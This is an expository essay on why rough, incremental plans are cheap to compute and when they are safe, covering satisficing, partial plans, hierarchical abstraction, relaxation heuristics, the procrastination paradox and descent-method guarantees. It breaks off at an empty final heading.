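# Rough plans: why they are cheap to compute and when relying on them is safe

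## What a rough plan is and why one might be enough

A rough plan fixes a direction and the next step or steps, and leaves later steps open. A full plan specifies every step for every contingency before anyone acts. People run most of their lives on rough plans. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all asked when acting on a rough plan is sensible and when it merely takes less computation.

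Suppose a walker in an unfamiliar town has no map, sees a tower above the roofs and wants to reach it. In planning research, the walker's state is their location and anything else that affects what they can do next, such as the time of day. An action changes the state, and here it means walking one street to the next corner. The goal is the state the walker wants, which is standing at the foot of the tower. A plan is a choice of actions meant to lead from the present state to the goal. Optimisation is the search for the option that scores best on some measure, such as the fewest minutes on foot.

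To make a full plan, the walker would find a map, compare the routes and write down every turn, with alternatives in case a street is closed. The rough plan is to take the street that points most directly at the tower and look again at the next corner. Looking again is called re-evaluation, which means checking along the way whether the current plan is still the best one. If a street is closed, the walker may work out a new route from that corner, which is called replanning.

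### The argument and what it assumes

The case for the rough plan runs as follows.

1. A full plan is costly to work out, because it takes time and information and the possible routes multiply at every junction.
2. The planner can take only one step at a time, so only the next step needs choosing now.
3. The planner can choose later steps later, and will know more by then.
4. So the planner should plan only far enough ahead to choose the next step well.

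In some problems, nobody can tell a good first step from a bad one without working out most of the rest. The 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a frame with one empty space, is an example, because putting one tile in place tends to push another out. *Initial Plan Generation*, part of an article on programs that start from a quick complete plan and then improve it, gives the 8-puzzle as a case where the usual planning methods are of little use. Those methods rely on the parts of a problem interacting only a little. A route through most towns meets that condition, because the street the walker takes at the first corner rarely spoils the choice at the fifth. It would not meet the condition if the walker had to cross a river with a single bridge.

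The argument also depends on several things that its premises leave out:

- Re-evaluation has to happen. A walker who picks a heading at the station and then stares at their shoes has a cheap plan and no correction.
- Errors have to show. In fog, or in lanes too narrow to see the tower from, the walker can look up at every corner and still drift.
- The direction has to be right on balance. Streets bend, and some steps lead away from the tower, which does little harm if the others more than make up for it. But if the walker wants the town hall and the tower belongs to the cathedral, careful steering only brings them to the wrong place sooner.
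- The planner has to be able to undo mistakes at a tolerable cost. A blind alley costs a few minutes. A gate that locks behind the walker is an irreversible step, one whose effects nobody can undo, or only at a cost comparable to what is at stake. If the tower is on the other side of that gate and there is no other way round, the walker has reached a dead end in the technical sense: a state from which the goal is out of reach.

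### Good enough instead of best

The economic theory of the early 1950s did not account for such a walker. It assumed a person who knows the options, attaches a payoff to every outcome and calculates which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon replied that there was no evidence that people do these calculations in any complex real choice. He treated limited computing power as one of the constraints on a rational agent, like a limit on how fast it can run.

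Simon's agent sets an aspiration level in advance, the least it will accept, and takes the first option that meets or exceeds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls this satisficing. The aspiration level can change, rising when acceptable options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. Simon thought chess players work this way, looking for a good move when they can't work out the best one. In two positions he tried, this cut the lines of play to examine from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100.

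Simon's example of a house sale compares a full plan with a rough one. The seller must accept or refuse each day's offers before seeing the next day's. Simon derived the best rule, which is to refuse any offer below the price the seller could expect by waiting and choosing optimally from the next day on. The seller finds these thresholds by working backwards from the last day. Suppose there are three days, with one offer a day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On the third day the seller must accept the offer, which averages $15,000, so on the second day they should refuse anything under $15,000. Half of the second day's offers are above that threshold, and those average $17,500. The other half of the time, the seller goes on to the third day and gets $15,000 on average. The average of $17,500 and $15,000 is $16,250, which is the threshold for the first day.

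The calculation is short, but it needs the odds of every offer on every remaining day. Simon suggested that a seller without those odds will start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust the price. He called this "a more bumbling kind of rationality" and thought it good enough for a wide range of practical cases.

Simon proposed judging a next step, without spelling out the steps after it, by a score with two parts, the immediate payoff and the value of the position the step leaves the agent in. The walker can score a street by how many minutes it takes and how close its far end is to the tower. The agent then doesn't have to choose a strategy for the whole sequence at the start, but finding the exact value of a position would still require working out the later steps. The walker instead uses the straight-line distance to the tower, which is a decent guide on most streets but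 a bad one on the wrong bank of a river.

How well settling for "good enough" works depends on what the planner could have known. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveyed more than sixty years of research and found that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the agent knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It can do better than more complex strategies when nobody can list the outcomes in advance, or when the best option is too hard to compute. So the walker's rough plan looks good partly because the walker has no map. If they had a phone that computed the shortest route in a second, that reason would no longer hold.

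### Plans with gaps in them

Even if only the next step needs choosing now, there may be reasons to plan beyond it. The philosopher Michael Bratman asked, "Why don't we just cross our bridges when we come to them?" In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he gave two answers. First, people often have too little time to think at the moment of action, so it helps to settle some things beforehand. Second, they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions.

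His example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because he has settled on it, his wife can plan to meet him. He hasn't decided how to get from the hotel to the airport, but the settled parts of his plan narrow the choice. He is seeing an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine and leaves only a cab or the bus.

Bratman had worked out the design behind this in 1988 with two artificial intelligence researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack. Their paper, *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, is about agents, human or robot, whose world changes while they think. They argued that such an agent's plans should be partial, because detailed plans for the far future are often wasted on an agent that cannot foresee it. A plan can leave stretches of time empty. It can also settle a goal and leave the means open, as when someone decides to buy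 a book but not yet how to pay. Leaving the means open makes it easier to fit in other plans. Spending all one's cash at lunch would rule out buying the book with cash, but not buying it with a credit card. Earlier planning programs had used partial plans only as steps toward a complete one, whereas Bratman, Israel and Pollack proposed acting on them while they were still incomplete.

They attached two conditions. The agent must fill each gap before the gap would cause the plan to fail. The plan must also be stable, meaning that the agent does not keep reconsidering it, because an agent that reconsiders everything at every turn saves no thinking. Stability conflicts with the need to drop a plan that has gone wrong, and the right balance depends on how fast the surroundings change and how much effort reconsidering takes. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*,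 argued that stability alone is an incomplete standard and added plasticity as a further norm.

All this qualifies the second premise. The planner only has to take the next step now, but it may be worth deciding some later parts of the plan now too. For example, a walker who has promised to meet a friend under the tower at six has good reason to fix the place and time now and leave only the choice of streets for later.

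### Handing the problem to a later self

*P₂B* (short for "Plan to P₂B Better"), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the broadest claim for rough plans. The claim is about instrumental goals, which an agent wants as means to something else. Some of these, such as staying alive or acquiring resources, serve almost any final goal, and writers on artificial intelligence call them convergent. According to the post, all the familiar convergent goals are special cases of bringing about more or better planning towards the final goal.

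Rough plans work through what the post calls "passing the buck". A planner who sees no obvious action that reaches the goal can often see one that would leave someone else, usually their own later self, better placed to reach it. For example, a person crossing a building while looking at their phone can glance up to see where a door handle is, which leaves them better placed to open the door a second later. "Better placed" can mean nearer the goal or able to approach it faster. Someone walking to a tower passes the buck by walking one street towards it, or by climbing some steps to see the streets ahead.

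The post restates Simon's "position" and adds a bolder conclusion, that planning is self-correcting because a planner with a poor picture of the world or too few options can try to improve them. The post is weak evidence for this and doesn't claim to be strong evidence. It defines planning so broadly that it concedes the claim is close to true by definition, and it defends the idea as a useful way of looking at agency. Self-correction also requires a planner who notices that something needs correcting, which the argument has to assume.

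The post offers little help in choosing among the many steps that would leave a later self better off. John Wentworth's *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* covers cases where nobody knows the route. It contrasts a school pupil who wants to become a doctor, and can follow known stages, with someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid materials, which nobody had yet managed. Wentworth suggests that the second person sketch several plans, treat each as a guess about how things might go, and work on the obstacles that turn up in most of them. In 1940 that might have meant learning to build prototypes quickly and to measure what happened inside them. For the walker it means finding the bridge, if most routes to the tower cross the river. Wentworth's main evidence is one self-reported case, in which his research priorities survived a change in his overall plan.

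### The planner who never acts

A planner that can always defer a problem might defer it forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a precise version of this worry, which they call the procrastination paradox, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, then next time it will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

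The agent justifies each postponement by the next one, never by an actual press of the button. In the formal version, the agent acts on proofs, and the problem comes from an axiom that whatever its successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same proof system, the axiom lets that system prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Without the axiom, the agent cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button, but it also cannot justify harmless changes to itself. Fallenstein and Soares describe partial repairs, the more promising of which can work with a discounted goal, where later rewards count for less.

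A reward for waiting is enough to create the trap, without any logic. Suppose the button gives one unit of reward for every step the agent has waited. Waiting one more step always looks better than pressing now, so an agent that always chooses the better-looking option never presses and gets nothing. Someone whose plan improves a little every day is in a similar position. A deadline solves the problem, and so does a penalty for delay. If each step of waiting also cuts the whole reward by a tenth, waiting increases the reward through the ninth step, leaves it unchanged at the tenth, and reduces it after that.

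*P₂B* answers this objection by arguing that although better planning serves nearly all other goals, a planner should not pursue it exclusively. It should take any obvious action that leads straight to its final goal. The post adds that endless preparation is mainly a hazard in toy problems, because a realistic planner can prepare while watching for a chance to reach its goal. The post acknowledges that agents often come to pursue a means, such as money, for its own sake.

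The reply is convincing for the walker on the move, since most of what they do to improve their position brings them nearer the tower. It is weaker for the walker who sits in a café studying maps, who may never see a street that looks obviously right and can always find another map. The reply needs a rule for when to stop preparing. Bratman and colleagues supply part of one, because their agent must fill a gap in the plan before it makes the plan fail, but that rule doesn't help when there is no deadline.

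Four kinds of evidence bear on how often the argument's assumptions hold. Mathematical arguments establish what follows when the assumptions hold exactly, and how much harm a single violation can do. Researchers can use computer tests and simulations to run the same planner thousands of times and vary how often it checks its situation. They need experiments on people to find out whether human planners notice their errors and act on them, because no proof can settle that. The records of policies, large projects and new firms come closest to the decisions people care about, but nobody can rerun those cases with a different plan.

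## Why a rough plan costs less to compute

Suppose the tower is twelve streets away and the walker can choose from three streets at every corner. There are three options for the first street, nine routes covering the first two, and 3¹² = 531,441 covering all twelve. In general, d steps with b choices at each give bᵈ sequences. Each added step multiplies the work of comparing them all by b, so a thirteenth street would raise the number of routes to 1,594,323.

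Now suppose the walker knows that a good route passes the market after four streets and the bridge after eight. That leaves three separate problems of four streets each. Each has 3⁴ = 81 sequences, which makes 243 in all, about one two-thousandth of the original number. The number falls this much because the planner adds the three counts, whereas a search of the whole route multiplies them.

Planning for every contingency takes even more computation. If each move can turn out in two ways, the planner has six combinations of move and outcome to consider at every step, which makes 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, sequences over 12 steps. Splitting the route at the market and the bridge cuts that to 3,888. Some experiments on people measure the computation in bits instead of sequences, but longer plans take a lot of it by either measure.

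### How hard planning can get

Finding a route through a town is easier than these counts suggest. Many sequences of turns end at the same corner, and a route-finding program that records which corners it has reached needs to work out the rest of the way from each corner only once. In a town with 300 corners, it does this at most 300 times.

Planning gets harder when the state has many parts. If the walker also has parcels to deliver, each one doubles the number of states, because it is either delivered or not. With twenty parcels, the 300 corners become about 315 million states.

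Theorists have studied how hard planning is in the worst case, when a program must handle any problem that can be written in a standard planning language. Deciding whether a plan exists, finding the shortest plan and finding the plan with the lowest total action cost are all PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer takes. "Complete" means that a fast method for planning would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and few researchers expect to.

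Bäckström and Jonsson's *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* turned this into estimates of running time. If a problem's state consists of v yes-or-no facts, there are 2ᵛ states. Unless a great many states offer an enormous choice of moves, a planner can find an optimal plan in time that grows only slightly faster than 2ᵛ. No planner can do much better in the worst case unless a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems is false. Each added fact therefore roughly doubles the worst-case time. The lower limit applies even to deciding whether any plan exists, so Simon's advice to settle for a good enough option doesn't protect against the worst case.

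Most problems are easier than the worst case, though. Hoffmann and Nebel, in *The FF Planning System*, examined the families of problems that researchers commonly used to test planning programs. In almost all of these families, a program can in principle find a plan in polynomial time if the plan doesn't have to be the best one. The difficulty is finding a method that exploits whatever makes these problems easy. Planning researchers have mostly tried two methods, abstraction and relaxation. Abstraction leaves out details, solves what remains and uses the solution as an outline to fill in. Relaxation drops some of the constraints and uses the solution to the easier problem only as a guide to which way to search.

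### Abstraction: outline first, details later

The figure of 243 does not include the computation needed to find good intermediate goals such as the market and the bridge.

In 1974 Earl Sacerdoti described a program called ABSTRIPS that found intermediate goals by solving a simpler problem first. Such planning programs describe an action by its effects and its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can take it. ABSTRIPS rated each precondition by how critical it was and first found a plan that satisfied only the most critical ones. Then it restored the next most critical preconditions, added steps wherever the plan no longer worked, and repeated this until it had restored them all.

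Knoblock's *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* gives the example of a robot that moves boxes between rooms. A planning program can ignore doors while it works out which rooms a box should pass through, because the robot can open the doors when it gets to them. But if the goal is to have a certain door closed, that door is no longer a detail, since the robot may need a route to reach it. Early programs used one fixed ranking of details for every problem in a given setting. Knoblock's program ALPINE worked out a new ranking for each problem, taking 0.3 to 4.5 seconds of computing time on the problems he tried. Its rankings guarantee that filling in details never undoes what the outline has achieved, but not that the details can be filled in.

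Richard Korf (1987) and Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1991) showed that, under ideal conditions, a hierarchy of outlines reduces the amount of search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. A plan twice as long then takes about twice as much work.

The derivation in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (Montgomery and Durfee, 1993) is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose there are three choices at each step, and each level of detail replaces every step of the outline above it with four smaller steps. A 16-step solution then takes one four-step outline and four pieces of four steps each. These five small problems have 81 possible sequences each, or 405 in all. A 64-step solution needs another level of 16 small problems, for a total of 21, and a 256-step solution needs 85.

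| Steps in the solution | Sequences without a hierarchy | Sequences with a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43,046,721 | 405 |
| 64 | about 3.4 × 10³⁰ | 1,701 |
| 256 | about 1.4 × 10¹²² | 6,885 |

We can count the work of choosing the walker's market and bridge in the same way. If there are also three choices at each of the outline's three long steps, the outline has 3³ = 27 possible sequences, which raises the total from 243 to 270.

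Knoblock's derivation rests on five assumptions, which Montgomery and Durfee repeat:

- Longer problems get more levels of outline. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the solution's length.
- Each level is longer than the one above it by the same factor.
- The pieces are all the same size.
- The planner ends up with the shortest solution, or at least one that is longer only by a constant factor.
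- The planner only ever has to backtrack inside a piece. It never has to throw away the outline, or redo one piece because of another.

Knoblock conceded in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* (1990) that his assumptions would be hard to guarantee in general. The Tower of Hanoi meets all of them. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A planner can ignore every disc except the largest, plan its single move, then add the next largest, and so on. When Montgomery and Durfee ran the puzzle on a computer, solving time grew linearly with solution length when the planner used this hierarchy and exponentially when it didn't.

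"Linear" here means linear in the number of moves. Each extra disc roughly doubles the moves, so even with a perfect hierarchy, planning time grows exponentially with the number of discs. The saving also depends on which search method the hierarchy is compared with. Knoblock (1990), in *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, found an exponential saving over breadth-first search, which examines all shorter sequences of moves before longer ones. The saving was smaller over depth-first search, which follows one sequence until it fails and often finds a solution without examining most of the possibilities.

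All of these programs fill in the whole outline before anyone acts, but a walker with a rough plan can stop planning much earlier. To leave the station, the walker needs to consider only 108 sequences, 27 for the outline and 81 for the first four streets. The other 162 can wait until the walker reaches the market. If everything goes as expected, this only postpones the work. If the bridge turns out to be closed, the walker has avoided planning a useless route on the far side.

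Dividing the work in advance also lets several planners share it. Montgomery and Durfee showed that if a separate processor takes each piece, the time to a solution can fall from linear to logarithmic. This requires the planners to start from a common outline and to have one processor for every piece at the most detailed level. When Montgomery and Durfee loosened the assumptions of their analysis far enough, the hierarchy added work with no benefit.

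### Relaxation: pretending the walls aren't there

Finding the shortest route through a maze can take a long search. Without the walls, the shortest route would be a straight line, and its length would be quick to calculate. Putting the walls back can't make the route shorter, so the straight-line distance never overestimates the real one. A search program can use this distance to decide which openings to try first. The walker does the same when they pick the street that points most directly at the tower.

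A rule like this, which guides a search without guaranteeing the answer, is called a heuristic. The maze heuristic saves work because the planner can calculate straight-line distance with a formula. If the planner had to search for the solution to the easier, or relaxed, problem, it might not save any work. Valtorta (2018) showed that searching through a hierarchy of relaxed problems doesn't reduce the effort of finding the best solution, unless there is some way to simplify the relaxed problem further.

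Hoffmann and Nebel's program FF (for "Fast-Forward") applies relaxation to problems with no geometry. In FF's language, each action has a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it deletes. Walking from the station to the market adds "at the market" and deletes "at the station". FF ignores the deletions, so in the relaxed problem true facts stay true, and after the walk the walker is at both the market and the station.

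Suppose the walker has to visit the market, one street west of the station, and the museum, one street east. The real plan takes three moves, because the walker has to come back through the station, while the relaxed plan takes two. Two is too low, but it is a usable estimate of the remaining work. FF can find a relaxed plan in polynomial time. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case, so FF uses one that may be longer than necessary.

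An earlier program, HSP, used the same relaxation but estimated the number of steps to each goal separately and added the estimates. When the goals were to open two doors with the same key, HSP counted fetching the key twice and got four steps. FF builds one relaxed plan for both goals, counts fetching the key once, and gets the correct total of three.

Much like the walker, FF looks outward from each state until it finds one with a lower estimate, moves there and doesn't backtrack. A later program, FF-Replan, runs FF again whenever events depart from the plan. FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the international planning competition in 2000, which is good evidence that a crude estimate can be enough on problems of that kind. It is weaker evidence about planning in general, because Hoffmann and Nebel designed FF by watching it work on common test problems, and they acknowledge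 that this biased it towards those problems.

Because it ignores deletions, FF's estimate also predictably misses some dead ends. If nothing ever stops being true, a walker who spends their only coin still has it, and one who goes through a self-locking gate is still outside. The estimate can therefore lead the search into a dead end. If the search then fails, FF starts again from the beginning with a slower, more thorough method. It can restart because it is still planning and hasn't carried out any actions.

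### A recipe for rules of thumb

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), an essay on how people plan for almost any goal they are given, John Wentworth argues that relaxation is a general recipe for producing heuristics. The planner lists the constraints, ignores most of them, solves what is left and uses the answer to narrow down the real problem. This recipe would also apply to problems where a heuristic such as straight-line distance is no help, like moderating an online debate. If he is right, a planner doesn't have to learn a new set of heuristics for each new goal, and rough planning can save computation on unfamiliar problems too.

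His everyday example is a trip to the grocery store. The shopper needs free time, a shop nearby, enough petrol, and a way to get the frozen food home before it melts. With a dozen shops around and a nearly full calendar, time limits the choice much more than location does. The shopper therefore ignores everything except time, finds a free slot, and then picks a shop near where they will be, without drawing up complete plans and comparing them.

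Wentworth also argues that heuristics depend mainly on the surroundings and much less on the goal. Someone short of time benefits from finding a free slot first, whether they are planning a shopping trip, a workout or a holiday, because the same shortage limits all three. Straight-line distance works as a heuristic for most pairs of places on a road map. A planner that has learned which constraints bind in its surroundings can therefore reuse that knowledge for new goals. It can also use the same search on parts of a problem. For example, someone looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento in the same way.

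Wentworth argues from examples and doesn't measure how often the recipe works. He limits his claim to a broad range of problems, since the worst cases above are an obstacle to solving every problem quickly. In a comment on the essay, Leon Lang objects that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction, because the planner already needs some sense of which constraints to drop. The grocery example supports this objection, since a shopper who ignored the calendar and began with petrol would get almost no guidance. The planner needs experience of the surroundings to get good heuristics from the recipe.

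### When the outline doesn't fit the details

Suppose the shopper finds a free slot at nine in the morning, then remembers the frozen food, which would melt at the office. They have to go back to the calendar. Going back once takes little computation, but in a plan with many levels, such revisions can take as much computation as the rough plan saved.

Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang call the condition that rules this out the downward refinement property. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever the full problem has a solution, the planner can fill in every outline without going back to change it. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, they observe that real hierarchies often lack the property. In their experiments, abstraction helped only where the planner could fill in most outlines, and elsewhere it sometimes slowed planning.

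To find out how much slower planning becomes, they analysed what happens when an outline works only some of the time. Let p be the probability that the planner can carry a given outline down to the next level of detail, and let B be the number of ways of filling it in there. A false start is an outline that leads to no workable plan, however the planner fills it in. To confirm that an outline is a false start, the planner has to examine every outline that grows out of it, and each one it examines leads to pB more on average.

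If B = 10 and p = 0.5, each outline leads to five more. With five levels to go, the planner must examine 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 outlines before it can abandon one false start. If p is only 0.05, each outline leads to half an outline on average, and the planner abandons the false start after examining about two. If p = 1, there are no false starts.

Outlines that look promising for several levels and then fail therefore take the most work, because hopeless outlines fail quickly and reliable ones don't fail. In Bacchus and Yang's analysis, the search takes little work when p is below 1/B or equal to 1. In between, a hierarchy of n levels multiplies the work by a factor that grows like (pB)ⁿ⁻¹. They add that the range below 1/B has little practical use. An outline usually has many possible refinements, so p would have to be tiny.

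Their model also suggests that a hierarchy usually does better if its levels are ordered so that the chance of success rises from top to bottom, because the planner then finds most failures before doing much work. For the walker, this means finding out whether the bridge is open before comparing the streets that lead to it.

Even a sound outline saves little if its pieces interfere with each other, which is why the 8-puzzle is hard. If the planner has to solve the walker's first two stretches together because they affect each other, the count rises from 243 to 3⁸ + 3⁴ = 6,642. If it has to solve all three together, the count returns to 531,441.

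### An outline that makes planning worse

Abstraction can be unsafe even when the downward refinement property holds, that is, when the planner can always fill in its outline. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) proved this in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, using a family of problems that have this property but in which the wrong outline makes both the search and the finished plan exponentially longer.

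Their construction is easiest to picture as rows of two lamps. Anyone can switch the lamps in the bottom row at any time. In every other row, the left lamp can be switched only while both lamps in the row below are on, and the right lamp only while both are off. All the lamps start off, and the goal is to have both lamps in the top row on.

With two rows, the best plan takes four steps:

1. Switch on the top right lamp, while the bottom row is still dark.
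2. Switch on one bottom lamp.
3. Switch on the other bottom lamp.
4. Switch on the top left lamp.

Someone who insists on lighting the top left lamp first needs six steps. They have to light both bottom lamps, light the top left, put both bottom lamps out, and then light the top right.

A hierarchical planner can make this mistake at the start and never revisit it. If it ranks the left lamp as the most important fact, its first outline is "light the left lamp". At the next level it adds "light the right lamp" at the end. All later levels insert steps between existing ones, so the order is fixed.

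In the good order, the planner has to light the row below only once, so each new row adds two steps to the plan. In the bad order, it has to light the row below and then put it out, and each of those jobs involves lighting and putting out the row beneath that, so each new row roughly doubles the length of the plan. With n lamps, the plan has n steps in the good order and 2^(n/2 + 1) − 2 steps in the bad one. For 20 lamps that is 20 steps against 2,046, and for 40 lamps it is 40 against 2,097,150.

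Every outline works at the next level, so the planner never has to backtrack, and it produces a correct plan that is far longer than necessary. The only one of Knoblock's assumptions that fails is that the final solution should be close to the shortest. A planner with no hierarchy can avoid the problem. Bäckström and Jonsson showed that an existing planner of this kind solves the lamp problem in polynomial time if it prefers to reuse steps already in its plan.

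There is also no easy way to pick the right hierarchy. The basic version of ALPINE can produce either one, because its rules don't favour either lamp. Bacchus and Yang's program, Highpoint, improves on ALPINE by estimating how likely each outline is to work, but here every outline works, so the estimates don't help. Bäckström and Jonsson proved that choosing the ordering that allows the shortest plan is NP-hard in general, and that even getting within a constant factor of the shortest plan is computationally difficult.

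This proves that the harm can happen on a problem built to produce it, but doesn't estimate how often it happens. The full version of ALPINE has a rule that merges neighbouring levels containing no goals, which would put most of the lamps on one level. Knoblock considered that the right behaviour for this problem, but Bäckström and Jonsson replied that their result still holds with the rule if every lamp is part of the goal. On the ordinary problems Knoblock tested, planning with ALPINE's hierarchies took much less search and led to shorter solutions than planning without them.

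## When later correction makes up for a poor start

A rough plan isn't worth using if correcting its mistakes takes more effort than careful planning would have taken. In a few simple settings, mathematicians can calculate exactly how much extra work those mistakes cause, and it is often small. In all of these settings the planner can undo any step, so a walker who goes the wrong way loses only the time it takes to go there and come back.

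### Roughly downhill

Suppose the walker is on a hillside in thick fog and wants to get to the bottom. They can feel the slope underfoot, but they misjudge the steepest way down and set off at an angle to it. How much this matters depends on how quickly the slope can change. Say the ground falls 20 metres for every 100 walked straight down, a slope of 20%, and the slope can change by at most one percentage point every ten metres.

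On the steepest line, the ground at worst flattens steadily and becomes level after 200 metres. The slope averages 10% over that distance, so the walker drops 20 metres. Beyond that the path might rise, so 200 metres is the longest step worth taking without looking.

A walker who heads 60 degrees off the steepest line starts on a slope of 10%, half the steepest slope, because the cosine of 60 degrees is a half. In the worst case, the path levels out after 100 metres. Its average slope over that distance is 5%, so the walker drops 5 metres. The guaranteed drop shrinks with the square of the cosine because the path starts half as steep as the steepest line and the walker has to stop after half the distance.

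Let g be the slope and L the most it can change per metre. A step of length s at angle t to the steepest way down lowers the walker by at least s·g·cos t − L·s²/2. *Convergence of Limited Communications Gradient Methods* (2016) applies this inequality to directions known only roughly. The guaranteed drop is largest when s is g·cos t/L, where it equals g²·cos² t/(2L).

| Angle off the steepest line | Slope along the path | Length of step | Guaranteed drop | Steps for the same guarantee |
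|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20% | 200 m | 20 m | 1 |
| 30° | 17.3% | 173 m | 15 m | 1.3 |
| 45° | 14.1% | 141 m | 10 m | 2 |
| 60° | 10% | 100 m | 5 m | 4 |
| 80° | 3.5% | 35 m | 0.6 m | 33 |
| 90° | 0% | none | none | no number is enough |

A walker heading 45 degrees off the steepest direction needs about twice as many steps, and one heading 60 degrees off needs about four times as many. The steps are also shorter, so the total distance is only 1.4 times as long at 45 degrees and twice as long at 60. At 90 degrees the walker is following the contour of the hill, and the guarantee no longer holds.

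A walker in fog who doesn't know how fast the slope can change can still find a good step length by trial. They try a long step and check whether the ground has dropped by at least a set fraction of the drop predicted from the starting slope. If it hasn't, they go back and try a shorter step. In *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean*, Zhang and Shum (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that this search always ends in an acceptable step, as long as the direction is even slightly downhill. They also formalised Zoutendijk's theorem, which uses a slightly stricter test. Each step that passes this test lowers the walker by at least a fixed multiple of g²·cos² t. If the hill has a bottom, the total drop is limited, so the walker must eventually reach ground that is nearly level.

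That last conclusion requires the angle to stay at least a fixed margin below 90 degrees, as *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) states. Suppose the walker's judgement gets worse as they tire, so that cos² t is a half on the first step, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. Every step goes downhill, but the angle approaches 90 degrees. Even if the slope stays at 20%, the guaranteed drops are 10 metres, 5 metres, 2.5 metres and so on, which never total more than 20 metres, however high the hill is.

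The points above are about getting lower, which is different from heading for the lowest point. In lecture notes on optimisation, Ahmadi (2018) points out that the steepest direction is the simplest choice but not always the fastest. The standard example is a long, narrow valley. Suppose the height above the lowest point is proportional to x² + 100y², where x is the distance along the valley and y the distance across it, and a walker stands at x = 100, y = 1. The steepest way down runs at 45 degrees to the valley, towards the far wall. The lowest point is about 44 degrees away from that line, almost straight along the valley. A walker who heads straight for it can reach it in one step. A walker who follows the steepest line for as long as it descends loses only 4% of their height, then has to turn at a right angle and do the same again. According to Ahmadi's notes, losing nine-tenths of the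 height this way takes 58 steps in a valley of this shape, and 231 if the 100 in the formula is replaced by 400. A direction other than the steepest can therefore be faster. Whichever downhill direction the walker chooses, they also stop wherever the ground is level, which may be in a hollow halfway down.

If the walker can't even feel the slope, they can try a fixed set of directions and move only when one of them leads lower. When none does, they stay put and shorten their stride. *Revisiting Theoretical Guarantees of Direct-Search Methods* (Dzahini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods of this kind. With the four compass directions, one is always within 45 degrees of the steepest line, so by the cos² rule the walker needs at most about twice as many steps. The loss can be much larger for a planner with more quantities to adjust. With 100 quantities, and a trial up and a trial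 down in each, the best of the 200 directions can be 84 degrees off. That multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 100, and each step may take 200 trials.

Trying one random direction and its opposite takes less computation because the total number of trials grows in proportion to the number of quantities, whereas with the fixed set it grows with the square of that number. Many of the random directions will be poor, but Dzahini and colleagues proved that this does no lasting harm if more than half of the tries include a good direction, meaning one within some fixed angle, smaller than 90 degrees, of the steepest line. The threshold of one half comes from a result about random walks.

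### More steps forward than back

The walker has n streets to cover on a straight road. Each step takes them one street forward with probability p and one street back otherwise. Their average progress per step is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 streets, so the trip should take n/(2p − 1) steps on average. With p = 0.6, covering 20 streets takes an average of 100 steps, 60 forward and 40 back, instead of 20.

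| Chance that a step goes forward | Average steps to cover 20 streets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 200 |
| 0.51 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | infinite |

Better judgement saves a walker the most steps when the walker's judgement is poor. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 saves 50 steps, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 saves 5.

Dividing the distance by the average speed isn't quite a proof, because when the walker stops depends on luck. Yuval Peres (2009), in *Math 523A Lecture 9*, completes the proof by first supposing that the walker gives up if they haven't reached street n after some large number of steps. When they stop, their average position is 2p − 1 times the average number of steps taken. They are never past street n, so the average number of steps is at most n/(2p − 1), however large the limit is. The average without a limit is therefore also finite, and a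 standard theorem then shows that it equals n/(2p − 1).

He shows that the average time is infinite at p = 0.5 by comparing two walkers who use the same sequence of random numbers. The first is slightly more likely to step forward than back, and the second is equally likely to do either, so the second is never ahead of the first. The second must therefore take at least as long on average as any walker with a forward bias, and that average grows without limit as the bias shrinks. The unbiased walker does eventually cover the 20 streets, despite the infinite average. With p = 0.4, the chance of ever covering them is about 1 in 3,300.

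Trip lengths also vary widely around the average. For p = 0.6 and 20 streets, the standard deviation is about 49 steps, so a trip of 150 steps would not be unusual.

The more serious limit is that the formula assumes the steps are independent. If a walker follows a map that has a 60% chance of being right and is otherwise upside down, any single step still has a 60% chance of going forward. But four walkers in ten go backwards for the whole trip, and more steps take them farther the wrong way. The condition that Dzahini and colleagues use guards against this, because it requires the chance of a good direction to be above one half whatever has happened before. A walker who follows a bad map doesn't meet that condition, but may meet it by looking up at the tower at each corner instead.

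### Treating the forecast as the truth

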